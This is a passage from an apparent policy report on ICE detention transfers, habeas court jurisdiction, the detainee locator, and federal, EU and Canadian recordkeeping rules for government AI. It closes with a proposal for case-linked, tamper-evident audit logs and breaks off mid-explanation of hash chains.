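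Some of the increase comes from ICE detaining more people. It held around 39,000 in December 2024 and more than 70,000 by the time of the lawmakers' letter, so it would have made more transfers even if it treated each person as before. That growth alone probably cannot explain a tripling, and the Marshall Project found that the final series of transfers before deportation rose far faster than the number of people detained.

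### Why the place decides the court

A habeas petition normally must be filed in the federal district where the government is holding the person. The leading case is *Rumsfeld v. Padilla* (2004). The government had moved José Padilla, a U.S. citizen it called an enemy combatant, from New York to a Navy jail in South Carolina. His lawyer filed in New York, and the Supreme Court held that this was the wrong court. A petition has to name the immediate custodian, usually the warden, and go to a court with authority over that custodian.

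Whether an immigrant arrested in 2026 goes home can depend on which court hears his case. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, recognizes that many detainees have a right to a bond hearing that the administration denies them. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has sided with the administration. Those three states have 14 of the 20 largest detention facilities, and nearly three-quarters of the people ICE deported in the first year of Trump's second term were last held there.

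A lawyer who files before ICE transfers a detained person can keep the case in the original court. M-J-M-A-'s lawyers filed their petition in Oregon eight minutes before ICE moved her to Washington State, which allowed Judge Kasubhai to hear officers testify about the ELITE app. If they had filed ten minutes later, the case would probably have gone to another judge, and the public might know much less about the app. Nearly a day passed before the locator showed where she was.

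The *Padilla* majority left room for an exception, noting that its rule cannot work when the government holds someone in an undisclosed place under an unknown custodian. Justice Anthony Kennedy, concurring, would have allowed a petition in the district a prisoner was moved from if the government moved him to make filing difficult or "was not forthcoming" about who held him and where.

Courts began using this exception in immigration cases in 2025, because ICE was moving people faster than lawyers could find them. Badar Khan Suri's lawyers filed in Virginia 43 minutes before a facility in Louisiana booked him in. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that a lawyer who cannot find a client after a reasonable inquiry may file where the client was last known to be and name a higher official as the custodian. In the case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a student whom ICE drove from Massachusetts to Vermont, the Second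 Circuit rejected an argument that would have left a detainee unable to file anywhere during the journey.

On November 13, 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs of the federal court in Massachusetts let Van Tran's petition stay there even though ICE had taken him to New York. Two decisions in Minnesota in January 2026 came out the same way. These examples come from a brief by lawyers who wanted another judge to apply the exception, so they may make it look more settled than it is.

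### Any Lucia Lopez Belloza, hour by hour

That brief was for Any Lucia Lopez Belloza, a 19-year-old student at Babson College in Massachusetts. She came from Honduras at age eight, and the government says an immigration judge ordered her removed in 2017, when she was about eleven. She did not know about the order. On November 20, 2025, she was about to fly to Texas to surprise her parents for Thanksgiving.

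*Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (Ross, Pomerleau, Dill and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the next two days from declarations, emails and government filings. The times are Eastern.

| Time | Where she was | What her family and lawyers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 20, 5:30 a.m. | Two plainclothes officers arrested her at her gate at Logan Airport | Nothing |
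| 10:56 a.m. | Boston field office, where officers had refused four requests for a call | She told her father where she was |
| From 2:02 p.m. | Same office; her last two calls from the United States | Her mother asked for her A-number, but officers would not let her see it; her father told her the family was trying to get a lawyer |
| 10:30–11 p.m. | Still in custody in Massachusetts | Her family hired lawyers |
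| Nov. 21, 8:33 a.m. | In shackles, on the way to a plane | The locator showed "Call ICE For Details" and the Boston office |
| 9:37–10:05 a.m. | Waiting for the plane | Her lawyers filed their appearance with ICE, reached a recording at the Boston office and called detention centers across New England |
| About 12:30 p.m. | On the plane | Nobody told the lawyers |
| 3:44 p.m. | In the air | Her father reported that the locator no longer listed her |
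| 4:48 p.m. | Landed in Harlingen, Texas | The locator returned zero results at about 5:30 |
| 6:00 p.m. | Still on her way to detention, according to her lawyers | Her lawyers filed a habeas petition in Massachusetts |
| 6:10 p.m. | Same | Burroughs barred ICE from moving her out of Massachusetts or the country |
| 8:25 p.m. | Booked into the Port Isabel detention center | An email alert told the lawyers she was in Texas |
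| Nov. 22, 3:00 a.m. | On a bus back to an airport | Her lawyers had a court order forbidding her removal |
| Afternoon | Honduras | She called her family and learned that she had lawyers |

The locator was roughly correct while she was still in Massachusetts. If her lawyers had filed when they first checked it, they would have been in the right court under any reading of *Padilla*. The government faulted them for not filing within hours of the arrest, but her family did not hire them until about 17 hours later, and they spent the next morning trying to confirm where she was. The practical lesson for lawyers is to file as soon as they have a plausible location and keep checking afterward.

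However, the locator did not cause the deportation. ICE received Burroughs's order within minutes, and Lopez Belloza stayed in Texas for nearly eleven more hours. The responsible officer thought the order no longer applied because she had already left Massachusetts, though it also barred her removal from the United States. He did not activate the alert that would have notified officers in Texas to stop her removal. ICE later called this a mistake.

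Judge Richard Stearns, who then took over the case, disagreed with Burroughs and limited the exception to cases in which the government "deliberately and in bad faith" hides or moves someone to prevent a petition. He also found that her lawyers had filed after she reached Port Isabel. They answered that she remembered boarding the bus in the dark, and the sun set in Harlingen at 6:39 p.m. Eastern, more than half an hour after they filed. ICE's entry put the booking at 8:25.

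There is a reasonable argument for Stearns's rule. *Padilla* was meant to give courts a clear test, and lawyers could often choose their judge if every late website update suspended that test. But a lawyer has little chance of proving bad faith within a day or two, because ICE holds the evidence of why it moved someone. The Fourth Circuit's requirement of a reasonable inquiry also guards against abuse, and a judge can immediately check whether a lawyer met it by asking which searches and calls the lawyer made.

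If ICE had arrested Lopez Belloza a year later, the locator would probably never have shown her, because she had a final removal order.

### What ICE knew and why it transfers people

The officer's explanation shows that ICE knew much more than her lawyers did. He set the order aside because he knew she had left Massachusetts, but at about the same time a search of the public site returned nothing. Someone at ICE had also picked the flight and the destination. ICE may therefore know where someone is even when a search of the site finds nothing. The gap between what ICE knows and what lawyers know may widen if ImmigrationOS, which ICE bought partly to manage deportation logistics, gives officers more information about each transfer.

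ICE's 2025 detention standards say officers considering a transfer should take into account whether the detainee has a lawyer in immigration court. A three-page checklist, which ICE released only after advocates sued for records, requires a senior official to approve a move out of the region if the detainee has a lawyer, close family or a pending case there. The standards also require officers to tell the detainee about the move just before departure, give him the new facility's contact details in writing, and contact his lawyer. But ICE can notify the lawyer up to 24 hours after the transfer. In Lopez Belloza's case, that would have allowed notice at 12:30 p.m. on November 22, more than nine hours after officers put her on the bus back to the airport.

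ICE gives ordinary reasons for most transfers, including bed space, medical care and security. An agency spokesperson told the Marshall Project that it is "categorically false" that transfers are being "weaponized," and that relatives and lawyers can "easily" find detainees through the locator. Bed space plausibly explains many of the moves, since the largest facilities are in the South and ICE has far more detainees than it did in 2024. Dan Gividen, a former ICE lawyer, believes the agency also wants to get as many people as possible into the Fifth Circuit. The transfer data can't show whether he is right, because people would end up in Texas and Louisiana under either explanation.

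Bed space is a less convincing explanation for ICE's transfers of Diana Elizabeth Cartagena Hueso, an asylum seeker detained in New Jersey in January 2026. ICE sent her to Oklahoma, then Texas, then back to Oklahoma, and moved her twice more within Texas before a judge ordered her release. The judge noted that officials never explained why they had moved her three times in two days, and concluded that the government's conduct "can now only be deemed intentional."

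### How much AI targeting contributes

Software could worsen these problems by helping ICE arrest more people than it has room for. If officers spend less time finding people, they can arrest more in a day, and a full detention center has to send people elsewhere. DHS claimed more than 50,000 arrests in August 2026. There is good evidence that arrest volume matters. The *Opinion Granting Permanent Injunction and Certifying Class* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerns ICE's holding rooms in Manhattan. In it, Judge Lewis Kaplan described an agency overwhelmed by the number of arrests.

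There is little evidence that AI produced the volume. The detention records the Marshall Project used show when and where ICE held people. Its analysis did not cover how officers found them, so it does not compare people found through ELITE with people picked up from jails. ICE has also hired thousands of officers, and some teams had daily arrest goals. Since July 2025, the no-bond policy has kept more people in detention, which fills beds without new arrests.

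Of the individual cases, M-J-M-A- is the clearest example of a rapid transfer after an operation in which officers had used ELITE. Mohamed, by contrast, came to ICE's office for an appointment. Officers were waiting for Lopez Belloza at her gate, which suggests that someone had compared a passenger record with a list of removal orders, but a simple database search could do that.

Data matching is more closely connected to the locator's September change. The addresses that ICE got from the IRS in 2025 belonged to people with final removal orders. If officers used one of those addresses to arrest someone today, the locator normally wouldn't show where ICE was holding that person. But officials chose to hide those records, and no software required them to.

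### What courts have tried

Judges have most often responded by forbidding a particular transfer. These orders work only if they arrive before the transfer and the right officer acts on them. Hueso's lawyer filed her petition in New Jersey on February 13, 2026. ICE sent her to Oklahoma on February 16, and the next day a New Jersey judge barred ICE from moving her out of state. ICE kept moving her after the order, but the New Jersey court could still order her release because her lawyer had already filed the petition there.

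ICE deported Lopez Belloza despite a court order issued in time to stop it. Stearns gave the government a chance to correct its mistake voluntarily, and when it declined, he ordered it on February 13 to facilitate her return within 14 days. ICE arranged a flight to Harlingen but told the court that it intended to deport her again once she was back in custody. In the same filing, the government asked Stearns to dismiss the petition, though it conceded that dismissal would not end the contempt proceedings over the violated order. She did not board the flight. Contempt might deter other officers from misreading an order, but it had not brought her back by early March.

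A court order that covers everyone in a facility can protect detainees without each of them needing a lawyer to file before a transfer. In Minnesota, a judge barred ICE from moving people out of state during their first 72 hours in detention, and extended the order in late March 2026. ICE also had to keep the locator current, provide free, private phone calls, and tell people where it was sending them. Three days would have been enough for Lopez Belloza's lawyers to file in Massachusetts, but the order applied only in Minnesota.

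Court orders requiring ICE to list people promptly seem to have worked best. When the agency hid people with final removal orders from its locator in September, it kept showing those held at a detention center in Adelanto, California, and at holding facilities in Minneapolis, New York and suburban Chicago, officials told the Associated Press. Judges had ordered prompt listing at all four. These exceptions suggest ICE could easily keep listing everyone else.

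Phone access has been harder to enforce. Outsiders can easily check whether a name appears on a website, but not whether ICE provides a private call. Kaplan issued temporary orders covering the Manhattan holding rooms in 2025, then found that ICE had failed to provide confidential legal calls and had exceeded crowding limits. In September 2026, he made the protections permanent and certified a class of detainees.

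In the same month, a Massachusetts judge ordered ICE to give detainees who request bond hearings three days' notice before moving them out of the First Circuit, according to Law360's *Judge Orders Feds To Wait 3 Days Before ICE Transfers*. Advance notice would have given Lopez Belloza time to tell her family where she was going, but the order might not have covered her, because people with final removal orders often cannot get a bond hearing.

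A lawsuit that four legal aid groups filed in Boston on October 28 may be the best hope of finding those people. In Greater Boston Legal Services' *Complaint for APA, Injunctive, and Declaratory Relief* (2026), the groups say they spend much more time looking for clients and sometimes never find people who had asked for help. They argue that ICE changed the locator without explaining why, which federal administrative law forbids, and that hiding clients violates lawyers' First Amendment right to advise them. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Greater Boston Legal Services et al. v. Mullin* (2026) lists the case as active.

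Lawyers have found partial workarounds. Some try to book a call with a client through an ICE scheduling program and learn the client's location if a facility accepts, but few detention centers use the program. Human Rights Watch offers a browser extension that searches the locator automatically, tries different combinations of a person's names and sends an alert when the entry changes. The extension would help Aguilar's wife if officers had entered his surnames differently, but it cannot find a record that ICE has removed from the site.

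## Laws that already require records and audits

Lawyers obtained most of the records in these cases through court orders. Even without a lawsuit, federal law requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of new systems, publish notices about the files they keep on people, and preserve evidence of their decisions. Since 2025, a White House memorandum has added safeguards for government AI that seriously affects people. But most of these rules concern how a system works in general, and few would preserve what an officer saw before a particular arrest.

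### Privacy assessments and Privacy Act notices

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information. The assessment describes what information the agency will collect, why, who will receive it and how the agency will protect it. A senior official reviews the document, and the agency publishes it if practicable, leaving out classified or sensitive details.

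An assessment of ELITE would help Tomás Aguilar's lawyer decide what to request, but ICE has not published one, and outsiders can do little about that. The privacy group EPIC sued over missing assessments for a voter-data commission and a proposed census question on citizenship, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2017 and 2019 that EPIC lacked standing.

The Privacy Act requires agencies to publish a notice for each "system of records," a set of files from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number. The notice describes the people and records in the system, how long the agency keeps the records, and the outside parties that may routinely receive them. For law enforcement systems, agencies can exempt themselves from describing the sources of the records, which is the information Aguilar's lawyer would most want.

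Officers can search ELITE by name or A-number, or draw a shape on its map to retrieve people by location. ICE could argue that the map search doesn't make ELITE a system of records, but that argument would be weak because of the other two kinds of search.

The Privacy Act also requires something close to a log. When an agency discloses someone's record to another agency, it must note the date, purpose and recipient and keep the note for at least five years. If CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, sent ICE the record of Aguilar's daughter, it should have a note of that disclosure. Like the rest of the act, the rule does not protect Aguilar himself. It also does not cover searches by an agency's own staff, and DHS treats ICE and CBP as one agency for this purpose.

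An official who willfully keeps a system of records without publishing a notice commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $5,000, but only federal prosecutors can bring the charge.

### Which AI results must agencies keep?

The Federal Records Act covers individual decisions as well as systems, requiring agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on August 21, 2026, explains how the act applies to AI materials, including inputs, outputs and audit trails.

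*Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Agencies should keep the results if they rely on them to make a decision, use them for official business, circulate them or add them to an agency system. They do not have to keep unused query results, material for an employee's "personal convenience," or data that the government uses but does not own.

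Under this guidance, ICE should keep the address and score that led officers to Aguilar's building, because officers relied on them. But the exceptions could still let ICE discard much of the context. If the search returned 40 people and the officer pursued one, ICE might treat the other 39 as unused results, though they would help show whether the officer had searched for a person or for a neighborhood. ICE might also decide that it doesn't have to keep a data broker's underlying record, because the broker owns it.

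Each agency decides what counts as a record. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue under the Federal Records Act to recover records an agency has wrongly given up. Later cases let them challenge an agency's recordkeeping guidelines, but that is of little use to someone who needs the record of a particular search. If records go missing, the National Archives can ask the attorney general to act.

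### The safeguards for "high-impact" AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its current AI rules for federal agencies in April 2025. The rules, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), label AI "high-impact" if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

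The memo presumes that certain uses meet this test, including police use of face recognition, tracking vehicles over time in public places, and risk assessments of foreign nationals in matters such as asylum and detention.

An agency using high-impact AI must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. The agency must also offer affected people a way to seek human review, when appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The assessment must examine data quality and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the tool.

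These duties could reveal that a tool is unreliable, but they would not necessarily preserve a record of its role in a particular arrest. M-25-21 doesn't require a log of each search. It calls for processes that enable traceability as part of monitoring, but only "where possible." It also dropped a rule from the 2024 memo it replaced that generally required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. Without notice, Aguilar would have no reason to seek a review.

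Officers were already using the face recognition app Mobile Fortify when DHS published its AI inventory in January 2026, but ICE had not met several of the requirements. It had not finished the impact assessment, set up monitoring or created an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

In July, more than three months after the deadline, DHS posted a revised inventory that filled in most of the missing entries for its high-impact tools. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology asking what had been happening with these tools between April and July. The inventory does not include that information, which would matter to anyone officers scanned during that period.

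M-25-21 does not bind state and local police. Some states have their own rules, such as California's SB 524 on AI-written police reports, but many local governments rely on what vendors choose to tell them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a 23-question form that hundreds of vendors have used to describe their AI products to public agencies, drawing on interviews with 19 vendors and officials and a review of 39 completed forms. Agencies wanted the form to help them assess risk, but vendors often treated it as marketing, and their answers frequently lacked the detail agencies needed to evaluate the product.

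### When an agency exempts its own tool

An agency can decide that a tool on M-25-21's list does not meet the definition of high-impact. An official documents the decision for the agency's chief AI officer, who has to send it to OMB only if OMB asks. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, as far as law and policy allow. The safeguards for high-impact AI then do not apply to the tool, though the chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time.

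In January, DHS listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, so it exempted nearly half of the combined total. The 51 high-impact uses were about a quarter of DHS's active uses, compared with about 12 percent of the 3,611 uses reported across federal agencies, a total cited in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). A higher share is to be expected because much of what DHS does is law enforcement.

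ELITE was one of the 46. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives two main reasons for not classifying it as high-impact: the AI only extracts and standardizes addresses, and officers check the results. The second reason is weak under M-25-21, because a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight." The memo's discussion of risk also includes AI that "merely informs the decision or action."

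The requirements in memo M-25-21 apply to the AI functions within a system, not the whole system, and its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. If ELITE's map, filters and confidence score follow only such rules, the memo would not cover the features that helped send officers to Woodburn.

DHS made further changes in July. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a license plate tool in operation since September 2025 back to "pilot" status and deleted its safeguard entries too. M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards, but only if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is less risky, the system's file contains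 less information.

ICE also retired the "Hurricane Score," which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Someone ICE detained because of a high score may still need the record of it. Under the National Archives guidance, ICE should still keep any score that officers relied on.

### Who can challenge an exemption?

OMB can ask to see the paperwork, and Congress can demand it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether anyone else can contest the decision. Aguilar could argue that exempting ELITE was arbitrary, which federal administrative law forbids. The government would probably respond that M-25-21 instructs agencies and gives outsiders no rights. It could add that ICE might have arrested him even if the agency had completed every safeguard.

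The exemption may be more useful as evidence. If government lawyers cite a high ELITE score to justify a stop, Aguilar's lawyer can point out that DHS has publicly said ELITE's output is not a principal basis for significant decisions. The government would then have to explain what other facts the officers had.

Caputo proposes giving courts more to review by adding to the record a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system used in an administrative action, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. In a class action about ICE policy, the dossier could add a great deal to a record like the eleven pages the government first produced in the Washington case. It would help less with a single street arrest, which usually has no administrative record of this kind.

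### Oversight inside Homeland Security

People who cannot sue could once turn to a few offices inside DHS. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints and advised the department on its policies. The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman inspected detention centers and helped individual detainees. In March 2025, DHS moved to eliminate nearly all the staff of both offices. Congress had created both offices, and after advocacy groups sued, DHS said it would continue the functions the law required.

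The department's inspector general had warned about its AI in an audit shortly before these cuts. DHS had issued guidance and appointed a chief AI officer but needed to do more to govern the technology, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Without stronger governance, the inspector general found, AI was more likely to infringe on people's safety and rights. An inspector general can still decline to investigate, as Joseph Cuffari did in August 2026 when members of Congress asked him to examine the detainee locator.

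Auditors also need an accurate list of tools to audit. In an earlier review, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the entries in its AI inventory were AI. One of the two cybersecurity tools GAO checked was not AI. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

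DHS gave its chief AI officer more power in a directive that took effect in September 2026. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the directive still bans the use of AI for improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals," but the chief AI officer can now waive any of its requirements, including that ban. Bowman objected that a rule the department can waive for itself is not a rule, and noted that the directive requires no independent review of a waiver, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiration date.

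The waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so DHS should still have to follow M-25-21's stricter procedure before waiving a safeguard for high-impact AI. That procedure requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days, annual recertification and a public summary. It does not apply to waivers of the surveillance ban, which is DHS's own rule. This matters in practice because ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract the same month for services that would allow the agency to monitor a million people. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive.

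The directive also narrowed the chief privacy officer's role from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it "complies" with them.

Congress could impose stronger duties. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Democrats introduced in early 2026, would bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition. A ban would prevent new scans, but courts would still need records of earlier ones. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

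### The European Union's logging rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs for high-risk uses of AI, which include many in policing, migration and border control. Its duties for these uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. Older systems used by public authorities generally must comply by August 2030, and the EU's large migration databases by the end of that year.

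Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A European log would contain much of what M-J-M-A-'s lawyers had to learn about Mobile Fortify from testimony. It would not have to include searches that found no match, though officers may act on those too, as they did in Oregon.

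Article 26 requires the users of a system, such as a police force, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short, since Judge Thurston held her hearing about seven months after the Sacramento raid, and a log kept for only the minimum period could have been deleted by then.

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be registered in an EU database. Police and migration uses go in a non-public section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can read. This protects investigative methods and gives regulators a list of systems to inspect, but a defense lawyer could not use the database to find out what software the police have.

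Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not depend on citizenship, so it would cover someone in Aguilar's position. However, EU or national law can restrict it, and it does not include access to the log. The registration and explanation rules depend on the high-risk classification, so they will probably have little effect before December 2027.

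The AI Act also lets a company decide that a product on the list is not high-risk. The company must document its reasons and show them to regulators on request, and it cannot exempt a system that profiles people. ELITE might still be hard to classify, because the migration list clearly covers identifying people, as Mobile Fortify does, but does not clearly cover finding their addresses.

### Canada's visa software

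Canada's federal government has had binding rules on automated decisions since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system from level I to level IV, with stricter duties at higher levels. Departments must also tell people about the automation, explain decisions to them and offer a way to challenge the result.

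Canada's immigration department uses one such system to sort applications for visitor visas. Since 2018, it has also used a tool called Chinook, which condenses applicants' files into simpler views so that officers can decide faster. The department says Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel that is not AI and makes no decisions. By that account, the directive does not apply to Chinook, even though the tool affects which parts of a file an officer sees.

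Officers typed working notes into Chinook's spreadsheets and then copied their final reasons into the department's main case system. The department generally did not keep the spreadsheets. An applicant could get the reasons but could not see how the tool had presented the file or whether the officer had opened the full application.

The Federal Court has mostly judged these refusals by the reasons that were kept. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur argued that software had produced his work permit refusal. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and he used the record to review whether it was reasonable. He reasoned that overturning a reasonable decision because of AI would "elevate process over substance."

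Reviewing only the final reasons works if they are specific enough to test against the application. Immigration lawyers complained that Chinook refusals were often generic, and a generic reason can fit a file that the officer barely read. In that case, the missing spreadsheet would have been the best evidence of what happened. A court that looks only at the final reasons also gives the department little incentive to save anything else.

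The visitor visa system is much better documented. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's impact assessment and a review by Canada's National Research Council with applicants' accounts, drawn from 3,227 posts on five Reddit immigration forums. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three that dealt specifically with visitor visas.

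According to the paperwork, the system sorts applications by complexity and can approve some applicants' eligibility, but only officers can refuse anyone. Officers do not see the system's rules or analysis. This makes them less likely to defer to the software, but also unable to tell an applicant how it affected the case. The department chose a decision tree, a relatively simple model, and kept it when reviewers suggested trying more complex ones, partly because it was easier to explain.

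The department rated the system level II, for moderate and reversible effects. Its assessment describes audit trails, bias tests and logs of when officers overrode the system, but many of these materials are not public. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk call for a long written answer.

Applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. One said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour layover, citing insufficient funds, although the friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop. Others shared waiting times or asked whether an American visa would help. Das and colleagues conclude that the safeguards let officials audit the system but do not help applicants understand their own cases. They also argue that the assessment overlooks the harm of long waits, which can keep a parent away from a birth or cause someone to lose a job.

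Only about 5 percent of the posts were in the visitor visa topics, and people who had trouble were probably more likely to write. The posts are good evidence that the published assessment did not answer applicants' questions, but they cannot show whether the software caused any delay or refusal. Only the unpublished logs could show whether the system treated applicants fairly.

| Law | What the agency must record | Who may see it | What happens if it is missing |
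|---|---|---|---|
| E-Government Act (U.S.) | Privacy impact assessment of a system | The public, with exceptions | Advocacy groups have struggled to establish standing to sue |
| Privacy Act (U.S.) | Public notice about files; notes of disclosures to other agencies | The public sees notices; citizens and permanent residents may see some disclosure notes | They can sue in some cases; willfully failing to publish a notice is a misdemeanor |
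| Federal Records Act (U.S.) | Decisions, including AI results that officials relied on | Requesters under the Freedom of Information Act, with exceptions; courts | The National Archives can ask the attorney general to act |
| M-25-21 (U.S.) | Impact assessment and safeguards for high-impact AI; reasons for exemptions | OMB; the public sees summaries | The agency must stop using the high-impact tool; individuals have no clear remedy |
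| AI Act (EU), mainly from December 2027 | Automatic logs, which users keep for at least six months; registration | Regulators; affected people can request an explanation | People can complain to a regulator, which may be able to impose penalties |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Impact assessment, tests and explanations of decisions | The public sees the assessment; many logs stay internal | A court can overturn an unreasonable decision, but a missing record may not be enough |

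## What a log must contain for a court to use it

Existing laws leave gaps at almost every stage between a database entry and a court hearing. In seven cases the record was incomplete at different points, and each time someone outside the agency had to notice the problem.

| Case | Stage where the trail broke | What was wrong with the record | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerardo Gonzalez's detainer | Data collection | False: a booking officer entered the wrong birthplace | Gonzalez, after a bondsman told him about the detainer |
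| Medicaid transfers | Data collection | Withheld, then partly absent: ICE could not list every copy | Lawyers for the states, after months of questions |
| Francisco Arteaga's face match | Record matching | Withheld: a trial judge refused his request for the candidates and scores | Arteaga's lawyers, who won on appeal |
| Woodburn arrests | The lead | Absent or withheld: no log of an ELITE search has surfaced | M-J-M-A-'s lawyers, through an officer's testimony |
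| Flock searches for ICE | The lead | Partly absent, later withheld: logs omitted what the cameras found, and Flock then cut officers' reasons from most copies | Researchers and reporters, through public-records requests |
| Sacramento arrest forms | Stop and arrest | Altered: a supervisor rewrote an agent's account | Judge Thurston, from drafts and video |
| Any Lucia Lopez Belloza's deportation | Custody and transfer | Absent: the locator had no entry while she was in the air | Her father and her lawyers |

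The table omits court review, the last of the six stages, because a person who never reaches a court or a reporter leaves no case to list. The case of Isael Lopez Mazariegos, one of the men arrested in Sacramento, nearly went unrecorded. ICE moved him through several detention centers and flew him to Louisiana, where he agreed to leave the country because he did not want to stay in detention. His account is public only because lawyers took his declaration.

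### The record each stage needs

The log should start with the source and date of each field in a person's file. A single source label for the whole file is not enough, because the address may come from an electric company and the birthplace from a jail. In Gonzalez's case, a source beside "Mexico" would have shown the ICE agent that the entry came from a police booking, not a birth record.

When software joins two entries, the log should keep the fields that matched, the score and the software version. Caputo proposes that each government AI system have a change log listing every retraining and new data source. If the record of Tomás Aguilar's address included a version number, his lawyer could look up how that version had performed in tests. Without it, the government might offer test results for a newer, better version.

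For the lead, the log should preserve what the officer saw, including the name typed or the shape drawn, the filters, every result with its score, and any safeguard the officer had turned off. It should also show how broad the lead was. In its order on the Sacramento raid, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California traced the raid to an operation that favored regions where a tracking system called ATrac showed the most people with enforceable removal orders. Four days before the raid, agents identified four previously deported people living in Sacramento, but nothing in the record placed any of them near the Home Depot. The forms did not explain how a lead to a city became a reason to enter one parking lot.

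The log also has to identify who or what ran the search, since a program may soon do so. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents, software that acts with little supervision. It cautions that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity. If an agent searches ELITE overnight and gives an officer ten names in the morning, the log should name both the agent and the person who set its task.

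Officers should log their reason for a stop before making it. Under ICE's January 2026 memo, officers must judge the likelihood of escape from facts they knew before the arrest, but they may write those facts down "as soon as practicable" afterward, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. By then they also know how the arrest turned out. The older DHS policy statement requires officers to document what they learn after an arrest separately, but nobody can check that they did. An entry that locks before the stop would separate what the officer knew beforehand from what they learned later. It could be as brief as a plate number and the name of the person sought, or "no named person."

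The log should keep every version of the officer's arrest narrative, including any draft by an AI program, with its author and time. Stops that end without an arrest need an entry too. In the Sacramento video, an agent approached a man in a yellow shirt, spoke to him briefly and walked away. The plaintiffs said the agent had detained the man, which the government denied. Thurston could not tell, because there was no record of the encounter.

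The last record is a list of custody moves, giving the facility, the departure and arrival times, the officer who ordered the move and the reason. ICE should create each entry when it schedules the move. If it waits until the next facility books the detainee in, the detainee disappears from the record during the journey, as Lopez Belloza did.

### One number for the whole case

ICE, CBP, a contractor, a data broker and a county jail may each hold part of this record, so the parts need a common number. The A-number is a poor choice because officers often do not know it at the time of the stop, citizens usually have none, and a bad match can put someone else's A-number on the record. The log should instead use a case number assigned when an officer opens a lead, or at the stop if there was no lead.

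Suppose an officer's search of Aguilar's building opens case 26-40718. That case number goes into the search log, the entry made before the stop, the I-213 and the booking record. At first the case has the A-number of the other Tomás Aguilar. When fingerprints reveal the mistake, an officer adds the correct A-number and marks the old one as an error, without deleting it.

ICE prints the case number on the papers it gives Aguilar, and he reads the number to his wife over the phone. Her lawyer enters an appearance under that number, and from then on the system sends the lawyer each custody entry. The lawyer can also cite the number in requests to the contractor and the broker, so there is no dispute over which Tomás Aguilar the requests concern.

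Lopez Belloza's lawyers filed their appearance with ICE while she was waiting for her plane. If their filing had linked them to a log of scheduled moves, they could have learned of the flight in time to petition the court in Massachusetts.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A log is more useful if a court can tell whether anyone has changed it. One method uses a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces 64-character digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

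In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the digests, then:

- d₁ = H(entry 1)
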